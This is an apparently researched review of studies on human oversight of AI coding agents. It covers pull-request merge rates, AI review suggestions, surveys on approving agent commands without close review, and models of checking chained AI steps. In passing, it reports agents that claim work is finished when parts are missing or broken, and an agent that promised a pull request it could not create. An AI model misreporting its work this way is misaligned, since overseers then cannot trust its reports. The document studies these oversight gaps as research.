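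The exact value of 0.25 deserves little weight. The researchers fitted two parameters to five values, used only the autocomplete results, and assumed that every stage works the same way. They call the result suggestive. The drop from lines to releases also doesn't measure how strict reviewers are. The biggest loss comes between lines and files, before a colleague has seen the code, and some of that loss may reflect padding, since agents tend to write longer code than people. Between a pull request and a release, someone also has to test the software and decide whether it is worth publishing.

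The amount of published software also rose without an increase in use. Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month before spring 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The new apps may be worse, or people may not be finding them.

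### Why maintainers turn down agents' pull requests

Individual decisions can be studied more closely in public repositories, because many agents leave a recognizable account name or label on their work. According to *VeeReview* (2026), the widely used AIDev collection contains 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 repositories.

Project maintainers merge pull requests from coding agents less often than those from people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports merge rates of 83.8% for agents and 91.0% for humans. The rate varies greatly between agents. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports 86% for Codex, 75% for Cursor, and about 55% each for Devin and GitHub Copilot.

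Some of this variation has causes other than the quality of the code. Copilot's agent opens a draft pull request and adds to it as it works, so an abandoned attempt can leave an unmerged pull request. A developer who discards a bad attempt before opening a pull request leaves no such record. The size of the change also matters. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis in which maintainers merged larger changes less often, whichever agent had written them.

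Two groups of researchers read rejected pull requests by hand to find out why they failed. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), reviewers had abandoned 38% of 600 rejected pull requests. Another 31% failed for reasons such as duplicating other work or being a test that nobody meant to merge, and 22% had problems in the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejections and found signs of technical failure in 36%, workflow reasons in 31%, and no visible reason in the remaining 33%, often because someone had closed the pull request without a comment.

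Most rejections are for reasons other than a fault. If maintainers reject 16% of agents' pull requests, and 22% to 36% of those rejections have a technical cause, then reviewers and automated tests together reject about 4% to 6% of pull requests for faults. This is a rough estimate because the shares come from different samples. It also excludes faults that reviewers noticed and agents repaired before the merge, which may account for most of what review achieves.

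Pull requests written by humans fail for similar reasons. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* cites a study of 350 unmerged pull requests from before coding agents existed, in which coordination problems mattered more than code defects.

Merging is also a poor guide to the quality of the code after the merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study that found this in 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. A maintainer who merges a fix has decided that it is good enough to accept, but may have run it or only glanced at it.

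### What developers do with an AI reviewer's suggestions

AI tools also review pull requests, and a person then decides whether to follow their advice. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, ending in November 2025. In many of them, the reviewer proposed replacement code that the author could apply directly. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if a later change moved the line closer to the proposed code and survived in the merged version.

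Developers adopted 56.5% of the suggestions that people made and 16.6% of those from AI agents. But the agents made more than three times as many suggestions, 88,011 against 25,673, so each group contributed about 14,500 adopted changes. Developers had to sort through more AI suggestions to get them, and left about 73,000 unused, compared with about 11,000 human ones.

Zhong and colleagues also examined 383 unused AI suggestions that had received a reply. The suggested code was wrong in 29% of cases, the developer chose another fix in 24%, and the suggestion was unnecessary in 16%. These developers had clearly thought about the suggestions. But most AI suggestions probably get no reply, because more than 85% of the conversations that an AI agent started ended with its first comment. The code's author may have read that comment and disagreed, or may never have read it.

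The low adoption rate contrasts with the result of Tufano and colleagues' experiment, in which reviewers kept most of GPT-4's comments. Reviewers in the experiment could follow the AI by leaving its comment in place, while developers on GitHub had to change code that they would then be responsible for. The extra effort may have made developers less likely to follow the AI, whereas in the emissions task extra effort made people more likely to follow it. However, the two studies of code review differ in too many other ways to prove that effort explains the contrast.

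People's review conversations had 11.8% more comments when an agent had written the code than when a human had. Some of the extra discussion had little to do with faults in the code. In one case, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent said it would create one, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it could not create pull requests on GitHub. The conversation lasted 16 turns. A rise in comments, like the one at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, may therefore partly reflect time that reviewers spent managing the agent.

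Account names also don't fully separate people from AI in this comparison. Developers can paste an AI's comment or code under their own name, and Zhong and colleagues had no way to detect this.

### Habit and the acceptance of suggestions

Developers still review AI output more often when accepting or rejecting the grey suggestions in the editor than at any other point. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company over six months. They wanted to predict, before a suggestion appeared, whether the developer would accept it, so that the editor could hide those the developer would probably reject.

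A developer's acceptance rate over the previous seven days was one of the best predictors of whether they would accept the next suggestion, with higher rates making acceptance more likely. Developers also accepted more suggestions in older versions of the editor. The length of a suggestion, its similarity to the code above it and the time it took to appear made no meaningful difference.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a small neural network on these records. It correctly classified 92% of suggestions in a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. Accuracy fell to 85% without the features describing the developer's habits, and to 83% without the editor version. The network had no information about what the suggestion contained or whether the code was correct.

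The records are not enough to show that developers press Tab out of habit, whatever is on the screen. A developer who writes routine code in a common language may get better suggestions than a colleague working on an obscure internal system, and would then accept more of them for good reason. Differences between editor versions may also reflect differences in suggestion quality. The company did not share which model had produced each suggestion, but it confirmed that newer editors came with newer models. It attributed the lower acceptance in newer versions to the models' training data having fallen behind changes in the editor and its code libraries.

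The paper also recommends that toolmakers worry less about speed, because developers seem willing to wait for longer and better suggestions. But the data do not show that a given developer prefers suggestions that are longer or slower to arrive. The length and waiting time that predicted acceptance were weekly averages for each developer, so they describe the kind of developer who accepts more suggestions.

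Developers at this company accepted about 10% of suggestions during the test period, compared with the 34% that Mozannar and colleagues found in their sessions. Many of the rejections were probably recorded because developers kept typing. Planting faulty suggestions would show whether the developers who accept the most suggestions also accept more of the faulty ones.

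## What developers and office workers report about their own checking

A usage log records that a developer accepted a suggestion, but not why. Researchers can ask about the reasons in surveys and interviews, where people can also describe their checking habits, what makes them hurry and how tiring the work is. But people can't report faults they didn't notice, such as a wrong `<=` in code they approved.

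### Careful with code, less careful with commands

A developer may read code closely but still approve an agent's commands with little review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about both habits. They asked how often respondents approved each of seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands or changing deployment settings, without close review. Of the respondents, 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one kind. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

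About half the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these 105 people, 64 (61%) often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 65 of the other 97 (67%).

Wu and colleagues compare the groups with an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. They were 64 to 41 (1.56) among the careful code reviewers and 65 to 32 (2.03) among the others. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.77, so the careful reviewers' odds were about a quarter lower. The confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 1.42, so their true odds could be anywhere from less than half those of the others to 42% higher. The survey is too small to rule out a link between the two habits, but many people have one without the other.

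Approving `npm test` for the fiftieth time without a close look may be sensible, and Wu and colleagues treat loose approval as a habit, not a mistake. They also didn't ask about standing rules that approve some commands in advance. A developer with many such rules sees mostly unusual requests, while one with none also answers many trivial ones, so two developers who give the same answer may be taking different risks. The answers also can't be used to calculate a detection rate like the 13.6% that Anthropic measured by planting dangerous commands.

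### Autonomy, awareness and diffs

Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to examine the agents' requests less closely. Respondents rated how independently their agents worked in eleven activities, such as testing and planning, which gave 77 pairs of an activity and a kind of action. In 48 of these pairs, more autonomy went with more frequent loose approval, though the correlations were weak to moderate (0.16 to 0.43). People who granted more autonomy also didn't use more safeguards.

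Autonomy in documentation and research was not linked to loose approval, which counts against the possibility that this pattern comes from respondents who tend to pick high numbers on any scale.

How much autonomy an agent got depended more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities explained 2%. Wu and colleagues suggest that teams agree on permissions instead of leaving them to each person's habits.

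Developers who had heard of problems with agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review. Nearly three quarters of respondents had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice such as writing passwords into code. Of these, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The first percentage is about 1.6 times the second, and the odds ratio is 3.02. After adjusting for recruitment channel and for how often and how long people had used agents, the odds ratio was 2.76. Its interval is wide, from 1.32 to 5.78, because only 46 people in the comparison had heard of no incident.

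Reading about a leaked password probably doesn't make people careless. Respondents who knew about incidents may have reported looser approval because they answer more prompts in a day, which the adjustment captures only roughly, or because they rely on watching the agent and interrupting it, as 57% of all respondents said they did. In either case, warnings alone seem to be a weak remedy. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported looser approval than the others for six of the seven kinds of action.

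Developers who inspected diffs gave loose approval less often than those who didn't for four kinds of action: reading secrets, using personal or customer data, changing production settings, and running destructive commands. The largest difference was −0.33, on a scale where zero means no difference. This means that in random pairings of a diff reader with a non-reader, the diff reader would give the lower answer more often than the higher one, by 33 percentage points.

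Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check before they approve. That makes sense for a changed settings file, but a diff doesn't show what a delete command will remove. Developers who read diffs may also simply be more careful. However, developers who consulted documentation while reviewing, which also seems careful, were more willing to let agents read secrets.

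These respondents are not a representative sample. Wu and colleagues recruited them mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 203 of 583 submissions. They dropped 251 that were completed in under 13 minutes, because the survey was designed to take 20 to 30. One rejected answer, presumably pasted from a chatbot, began "A strong survey response would be:". The results on code review and approval held in both groups, but some awareness estimates were too uncertain to show whether the results held among the LinkedIn recruits alone.

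### Why people approve code they don't understand

Of these developers, 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. They most often gave this rating to understanding and reviewing code they had not written. 41% often saw agents report work as finished when parts of it were missing or broken.

Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, which can't be seen in a log. Agreement had small correlations with finding it demanding to handle approval requests and other interruptions (0.22) and to monitor agents while doing something else (0.24). Approval requests may wear people down until they accept code they would otherwise question. The effect could also run the other way, because supervising an agent is harder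 for someone who has already lost track of the code.

The most common reason developers gave for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%). Only 34% said they stepped in because an agent was about to run a risky command, though such commands are presumably rarer than misunderstandings. Only 20% kept or audited a record of what their agents did, so most would struggle to find out later about a command that left no trace in the code.

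The survey also asked what would persuade people to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 people who wrote an answer, two thirds mentioned reliability, and 59% wanted agents whose actions people could limit, see or undo. One respondent would give an agent broad freedom if it was very unlikely to cause a "large, silent failure".

### Reviewers at one large software company

Developers who review colleagues' pull requests see the same code differently. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 developers at the same company in July and August 2026.

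Among those who could compare their work with the time before AI wrote code, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns like design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Some welcomed this because AI tools now catch many small faults before a person looks. But reviewers also have less choice about how they review. For 47%, changes were too large at least half the time, and 35% reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time. Authors also discuss design with reviewers less in advance, according to 44% (20% disagreed), so questions that colleagues once settled before coding now come up in review.

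In the discount example, a reviewer who thinks about design is more likely to ask which other pages use the function, and might prevent the problem with refunds, but is probably less likely to pause and check the `<=`.

Authors also seem to know their own changes less well. Asked how often authors cannot explain a change when a reviewer asks about it, 49% of respondents said more often than before AI, and 26% said less often. One interviewee reported the answer "AI just did this and I left it like that." Another had used review comments to guide an author's agent, but the agent still failed to do the work properly. This interviewee felt that responsibility had moved from authors to reviewers.

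Among respondents, 47% said that descriptions of changes now lack necessary context less often, while 20% said more often. This doesn't contradict the complaint about authors, because an agent can write a full description of code that its user couldn't explain. Respondents also said that authors now leave review comments unaddressed less often, although interviewees had complained that this happened more often. Newman and colleagues point out that the interviewees were senior developers with unusually heavy review loads, who may see more of the bad cases.

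AI review tools have not solved the problem of review volume. Among respondents, 62% found it difficult to keep up with reviews and 18% did not. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't. The interviews suggest that overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help, so the tools may not have caused the difficulty. A one-time survey can't show how the people who used AI would have coped without it.

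Among users, 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said that it had made their reviews faster. But impressions of speed can be wrong. Wu and colleagues note that the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Records from firms that adopted agents also show reviews taking longer. And 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that they had not looked closely enough themselves after relying on an AI review.

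Newman and colleagues emailed 28,130 people, and 9% gave usable answers. Of those, 62% reported difficulty keeping up. Overloaded reviewers may have been more likely to reply because they wanted to complain, or less likely because they were too busy. If only 40% of those who didn't reply would have reported difficulty, the figure for everyone invited would be 42%. The results also come from a single company where developers have generous access to AI.

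### Which strategies reviewers found most helpful

Newman and colleagues also asked which changes to review practice had helped. The table shows the share of respondents who had used each selected strategy or seen it used, and the share who named it among the two most helpful.

| Strategy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
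| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Better documentation of unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before anyone reviews them | 41% | 15% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |
| Blocking changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

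The two favourites both require more work from the author. In a self-review, the author reads code that an agent may have written and that the author may not have read before. A note on intent gives the reviewer something to compare the code with. If the discount change had come with the note "codes stay valid on their expiry date", a reviewer who had never seen the shop's terms could tell that `<=` was wrong. The author would need to write the note, since an agent that misread the terms would probably describe them wrongly too.

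For AI review tools, respondents picked favourites from the strategies they had used. Since people had tried different ones, the researchers fitted a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each strategy $i$ a weight $w_i$. The probability that a person who has used the set of strategies $S$ ranks $i$ first is

$$P(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}.$$

Having authors run an AI review before they submit a change had the highest weight, 0.29. Running several passes or several agents on one change had a weight of 0.20, and giving the tool team-specific instructions had a weight of 0.11. Someone who had used only the first two practices would have a 59% probability (0.29/0.49) of preferring the first. The confidence intervals of these two weights overlap, so their order is uncertain.

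These rankings record opinions, and nobody counted faults before and after. The respondents also answered as reviewers, who save time when authors do the checking, so authors might have ranked the strategies differently.

### A causal theory from blogs and forums

More code, unfamiliar code and unclear intent each make review harder in a different way. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects by building a causal theory from what programmers write in public. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads and randomly sampled 3,100 of the recent ones about code review. Language models labelled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. Of the sampled documents, 2,669 yielded labels. The researchers then worked out by hand how the claims fitted together, identifying 26 factors and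 67 causal links.

Many factors act through review depth, the amount of attention a reviewer pays to a change. A higher load reduces depth directly, because people skim, and indirectly, because they lose the motivation to review well. Clean-looking code also reduces depth by putting reviewers at ease, though a sceptical reviewer can resist this.

A reviewer who pays full attention can still miss a fault if nobody has said what the code is supposed to do. More hours for review would help with a heavy load but not with missing intent. This may be one reason Newman and colleagues' respondents rated context on intent so much higher than extra hours.

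The theory also predicts that as review shifts towards design, reviewers who look only at intent, however attentively, will stop learning how the code works and become worse at judging later changes. As one programmer put it, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." Newman and colleagues' survey gives this prediction only weak support so far, since 43% of respondents said review had become less valuable for understanding the codebase and 38% disagreed.

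Agarwal and colleagues present the theory as a set of claims to test. Vendors and enthusiasts write more blog posts than contented or indifferent programmers do, and a language model may have written some of the posts. The researchers left three links undecided, including whether fully automated review improves code quality, because their sources disagreed.

They turned to opinions because their GitHub data were ambiguous. The share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the share for human-written code. But the only reviewer was often the developer who had started the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if they count as the author.

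### Confidence and checking in office work

Office workers often check AI output without a test to run or a colleague to review it after them. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, including teachers, a nurse and a lawyer. The participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. For each task, they also rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in the AI's ability to do it, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output.

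With $q$ as the probability that a person reports critical thinking, the relevant part of the researchers' model is

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \dots - 0.69\,C_{\text{AI}} + 0.26\,C_{\text{self}} + 0.31\,C_{\text{eval}}.$$

Each extra point of confidence in the AI roughly halves the odds that a person thinks critically (it multiplies them by $e^{-0.69}$). If the clerk who answers complaints has a 60% chance of thinking critically about a draft, the odds are 1.5. One more point of confidence in the AI lowers the odds to 0.75 and the chance to 43%. An extra point of confidence in one's own ability raises the odds by about 30%, and an extra point of confidence in evaluating the output raises them by about 36%. A person's general trust in AI made no clear difference once the statistical model included these task-specific ratings.

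Checking less when the AI is good at a task can be reasonable. Someone who trusts a chatbot with spelling but not with case law should spend more time checking the case law. The result is worrying only if people's confidence exceeds the AI's reliability, and the survey did not measure whether any output was correct. It also can't show whether confidence reduces checking or whether people who rarely check stay confident because they find few errors.

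The written answers include reasons that a log would not record. Eighty-three people mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, and 55 thought the task too trivial for critical thinking. Another 58 had trouble judging the output, for example because they didn't know the subject, and 44 lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota used AI to save time and had little time left to think about the result. A marketing writer left the checking to another part of the team, which works only if those colleagues know that nobody has checked the text yet. People took more care when a mistake could hurt them. One pharmacist, for example, double-checked a document because an error might lead to suspension.

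Lee and colleagues showed participants examples of critical thinking before asking about it, which may have encouraged them to report it. Some participants also confused spending less effort on the task with thinking less critically about it. The participants came from Prolific, and 72% were under 35.

### Reports of missed faults

A few surveys cover the faults themselves. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, and all but one had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read code carefully reported fewer such bugs, but people can report only the bugs they know about. Careless readers may never learn of theirs, in which case careful reading helps more than the survey suggests. People who describe themselves as careful may also be slower to admit mistakes, which would make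 careful reading look more helpful than it is.

People's confidence in their own checking is a poor substitute for counting faults. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) analyses 527 accounts by researchers who write code for their work. More than half described running the code, but few mentioned automated tests or a second reader. Their confidence in their evaluation was unrelated to the checks they reported and mostly followed their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

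The wording of a question also matters. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for people who manage software teams. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. Only 52% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said that they *carefully* reviewed that much. The two groups differ, but it is also easier to agree that code is reviewed "manually" than "carefully". In the LeadDev survey, 58% said they understood the intent of AI-written code but not every detail.

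People's review practices can also differ from what they think should happen. In *The Illusion of Relief* (2026), a survey of 44 practitioners in software organizations, 39 wanted humans to keep control of final decisions, but only 23 said experts reviewed outputs individually.

The LeadDev survey also found that 45% of respondents saw review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor benefits from that finding because it sells a remedy, but Newman and colleagues' respondents described similar pressure in a study with no such sponsor. Only 22% of the LeadDev respondents said their organizations tracked defects that reached customers, so most couldn't use such a count to check their impressions of how well review was working.

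## A model of checking once at the end of a chain

If review is the bottleneck, as many of these developers report, a firm can save reviewers' time by asking them to check less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of that choice. Demirer also co-wrote the study of code and releases on GitHub, but this paper is mostly theory. Co-author Peyman Shahidi told MIT Sloan that the aim was to understand how AI affects whole systems of work as well as single tasks.

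In the model, work consists of steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step manually, or have AI do it and then check the output, in which case the step is "augmented". A step is "automated" if AI does it and passes the output to the next AI step without a person looking at it. In a chain, every step except the last is automated.

The paper's example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps as a chain, the data scientist reads the draft report but never looks at the data or the analysis.

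### What a chain costs

Let $t$ be the time a person needs to instruct the AI and check the last step once, and let $q_1, \dots, q_n$ be the AI's chances of getting each step right. The chain works only if every step does, and the person repeats it until it works. The expected time is therefore

$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}.$$

A chain that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average and takes $2t$. This formula doesn't count the AI's running time. Adding a step doesn't change $t$, because Demirer and colleagues assume that reading a report takes equally long whether the AI only analysed the data or also fetched it.

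An example in the paper has two steps. The first is hard for AI and takes a person 6 units of time by hand, or 3.5 for each AI attempt that the person checks. The second is easy for AI and takes 8 units by hand, or 4 per AI attempt. The AI's quality, $\alpha$, ranges from 0 to 1. The AI succeeds at the hard step with probability $\alpha^{11}$ and at the easy step with probability $\alpha$. The table shows the expected times calculated from these numbers at two levels of quality.

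| Arrangement | $\alpha = 0.80$ | $\alpha = 0.93$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both steps by hand | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Hard step by hand, easy step by AI with a check | 11.0 | 10.3 |
| Both steps by AI, each with a check | 45.7 | 12.1 |
| Both steps by AI, with one check at the end | 58.2 | 9.6 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.93, the AI gets the hard step right only 45% of the time. On its own, that step is better left to a person, who needs 6 units, compared with an average of 7.8 with AI. But the two steps together take the fewest units when AI does both and a person checks only the second. Nobody then writes instructions for the hard step or looks at its output, so the only added work is the extra attempts its failures cause. Those attempts add 5.3 units to the easy step's 4.3, which is less than the 6 units a person would add by doing the hard step.

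This is how a step that people do better than AI can lose its own human check. The incentive to leave such a step to AI is stronger when it sits between two steps that AI does well, because a person who took it over would also have to check the AI's work before and after it. In a three-step example, the work takes 15.6 units of time with chaining and 35.4 without. Demirer and colleagues prove that however large the person's advantage at a step, leaving it to AI can still take the least total time, depending on the time needed for the neighbouring steps, provided the AI succeeds at least occasionally.

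The change can also be sudden. In the two-step example, a person should do the hard step by hand until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.92, and stop looking at it altogether above that. At that point, the AI still fails at the hard step about 60% of the time. So a slight improvement in the model can lead to a person being removed from a step where the AI is still unreliable.

### The order of the steps

The order of a job's steps can determine whether a firm uses AI. Suppose a job has four steps that each take 7 minutes by hand. AI can't do two of them. At each of the other two, it succeeds 70% of the time, and an attempt takes 5 minutes of a person's time. Doing one of these steps with AI takes 5/0.7, or 7.1 minutes, so doing it by hand is slightly faster. If the two steps are apart, the person does the whole job by hand in 28 minutes. If they are next to each other, AI can do both in a chain that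 takes 5/0.49, or 10.2 minutes, and the whole job takes 24.2 minutes.

The February 2026 version of the paper gives an example in which AI is worth using whether the steps are alternated or grouped, but their order changes the number of checks. Each step of a 20-step job takes 5 units by hand or 1 unit per AI attempt, and AI always succeeds at half the steps and rarely at the rest. The job takes 60 units in total, with ten separate checks of AI output, when the two kinds of step alternate, and 51 units, with one check, when they are grouped.

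Real jobs differ in the same way. Demirer and colleagues expect lecturers to gain more from chains than tutors, because a lecturer prepares background research, slides and examples in one block, while questions to and from the student interrupt a tutor's preparation.

### Tests on occupations and business processes

To test the model, the researchers used O*NET, a US database that breaks more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. They used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to identify which tasks people use AI for. O*NET doesn't list tasks in order, so the researchers asked a GPT model to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order.

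Tasks done with AI appeared next to each other more often than in 1,000 random reorderings, though the average run was only 1.45 tasks long. Among similar tasks in different occupations, people were more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the tasks immediately before and after. AI use two tasks away mattered much less.

The model also predicts that people will use less AI where the suitable tasks are scattered. The evidence is mixed. In O*NET, the estimated effect had the predicted sign but was too small to distinguish from zero, although the February version had reported a significant effect in occupations under one of its two measures of scattering. The newer version adds 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, from a catalogue in which practitioners recorded the order of the work. Among these groups, a one-standard-deviation increase in scattering went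 with a decrease of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done by AI.

Demirer and colleagues think the effect shows up in the catalogue because the order of its steps is recorded rather than guessed. That is plausible, but the catalogue has its own weakness, because the researchers had to infer where people use AI. They matched each step to the most similar O*NET task, which left only 4% of the steps counted as done by AI.

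The bigger limitation for human review is that the tests count a task as done by AI whether or not a person checked it. The tests support the idea that AI use clusters within a workflow, but in a run of three AI tasks, a person may have checked each one separately.

### When the person misses some failures

The cost formula assumes that the person recognises every failed attempt, since otherwise they would not know when to try again. The data scientist would have to notice from the draft report that the AI had fetched last year's sales figures, even if the analysis was correct and the text read well.

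It is easy to relax this assumption. Let $Q$ be the chance that the whole chain succeeds, and $d$ the detection rate. The person accepts an attempt if it is sound, which has probability $Q$, or if it is faulty and they miss the fault, which has probability $(1-Q)(1-d)$. They send everything else back for another attempt. The faulty share of accepted work is then

$$F = \frac{(1-Q)(1-d)}{Q + (1-Q)(1-d)},$$

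and the expected number of checks is one divided by the same denominator. If $d$ is 1, nothing faulty gets through and the number of checks is $1/Q$, as in the original formula.

In the two-step example with $\alpha$ at 0.93, the chain succeeds 42% of the time. If the person catches 80% of failures, 22% of the accepted work is faulty. If the person instead does the hard step by hand without mistakes and checks the easy one just as well, only 1.5% is faulty. The chain's time advantage is larger than before, at 7.5 units against 10.2, because an unnoticed fault doesn't lead to another attempt. A firm that recorded only the time spent would therefore rate less careful reviewers as more efficient.

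### Ten checks or one

The same formula can compare one final check with a check after every step. If the AI succeeds 95% of the time at each of ten steps, the whole chain succeeds 59.9% of the time. For step-by-step checking, the formula gives the chance that each accepted step is faulty, and the finished work is sound only if all ten accepted steps are sound. The results below are an illustration, and none of the papers reports them.

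| When the person checks | Detection rate | Faulty share of accepted work | Expected number of checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the last step | 80% | 11.8% | 1.5 |
| After the last step | 40% | 28.7% | 1.2 |
| After every step | 80% | 9.9% | 10.4 |
| After every step | 13.6% | 35.9% | 10.1 |

Without any check, 40.1% of the work would be faulty. The 13.6% detection rate comes from Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, where testers saw dangerous commands rather than finished steps. It serves here as an example of how badly people can do when a tool often asks for their approval.

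At a detection rate of 80%, checking every step instead of once at the end lowers the faulty share from 11.8% to 9.9%, but takes seven times as many checks. If the rate is 13.6% in both arrangements, the share falls from 36.7% to 35.9%. The gain is small because nearly four in five failed runs contain only one faulty step, and the person has one chance to catch that fault in either arrangement. Extra checks help only with the remaining runs, which contain several faults.

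Whether checking every step is safer than checking once at the end depends mostly on how the detection rate changes when there are more checks. If a final check catches 80% of failures, checking every step is safer only if each check catches more than about 76% of faults. If the final check catches 40%, the threshold is about 35%. People might clear these thresholds easily, because one step is smaller and simpler to judge than the combined output of ten steps. They might also fall far short, because they stop paying attention.

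In the discount example, a programmer who reads a four-line outline can notice that it leaves out the loyalty codes, an omission that is much harder to spot in the finished diff. But if the agent also asks the programmer to approve each file it reads, those approvals don't help catch the omission and may leave less attention for the outline.

### Trying again and looking twice

In the original model, repeating a chain is harmless because the person rejects every failure. With an imperfect check, each new attempt is another chance for faulty work to pass. If all tasks are equally difficult, the share of accepted work that is faulty stays the same, because sound work gets the same extra chances. But the AI may be unable to do some tasks at all, and repeating those only gives faulty work more chances to pass.

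Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of success per attempt on 90 of 100 tasks and no chance on the other ten, and the person catches 80% of failures. If the AI gets one attempt per task, the person accepts about 85 results, and 4.5% of these are faulty. If the AI can retry until the person accepts a result, the person eventually accepts one for every task, including the ten impossible ones, and the faulty share rises to 12%.

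*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) analyses a similar arrangement in which an automatic checker scores each attempt and an expert takes over after a set number of failures. The paper proves that allowing more attempts or lowering the passing score can increase the share of work done without the expert, but that neither guarantees better output. It is therefore useful to limit chains by handing a task to a person after two or three rejections, since repeated failure suggests that the AI may not be able to do the task.

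Looking at the same output more than once can help. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a paper on how workers decide what to delegate, gives the combined detection rate of several rounds of checking as

$$1 - (1-\delta_1)(1-\delta_2)\cdots(1-\delta_T),$$

where $\delta_1$ to $\delta_T$ are the rates for each round. Two reviewers who each catch 40% of failures would together catch 64%. In the ten-step example, a second reviewer at the end would lower the faulty share from 28.7% to 19.4%. Each attempt needs at most two looks, so this takes about 2.5 looks in total, far fewer than checking every step.

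This calculation assumes that faults reviewers miss in one round are no harder than average to catch in the next. The experiment by Braz and colleagues suggests they are harder, because most reviewers who missed the unchecked quantity missed it again on a second reading, even after a warning. A second reviewer with different knowledge, such as a colleague who maintains the returns page, should help more than having the same person look again.

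### Putting a few checks in between

A firm can also check more than once but fewer than ten times. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing when an agent should stop and ask. The method draws on a study in which eight people supervised agents on tasks such as booking travel. When a result looked wrong, most went back through the agent's steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

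The method estimates how long each of these stages takes and how likely the agent is to fail at each step. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time. Confirming the work so far at a checkpoint always takes time, but if there is a mistake, the person has fewer steps to search and the agent has fewer to redo.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 48 people from a university, using simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. Each person did similar tasks with checkpoints and with only a final check. Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the agent's mistake came early, saved almost nothing when it came in the middle, and made the task 4.5% longer when it came late.

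The recommendation differs from Demirer and colleagues' partly because the two models count time differently. In the experiment, waiting for the agent took up 78% of the time, so avoiding repeated work mattered a great deal. The chain model includes only the time a person spends instructing and checking, so it suits a programmer who does something else while the agent runs, whereas Zhou and colleagues' model suits one who waits.

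The experiment also gives a reason to think that longer chains take longer to check. Each confirmation was 38% shorter with checkpoints, because participants had to think only about the most recent steps. If $t$ grows with the length of the chain, long chains save less time than the formula implies. If people don't take the extra time, they may miss more errors.

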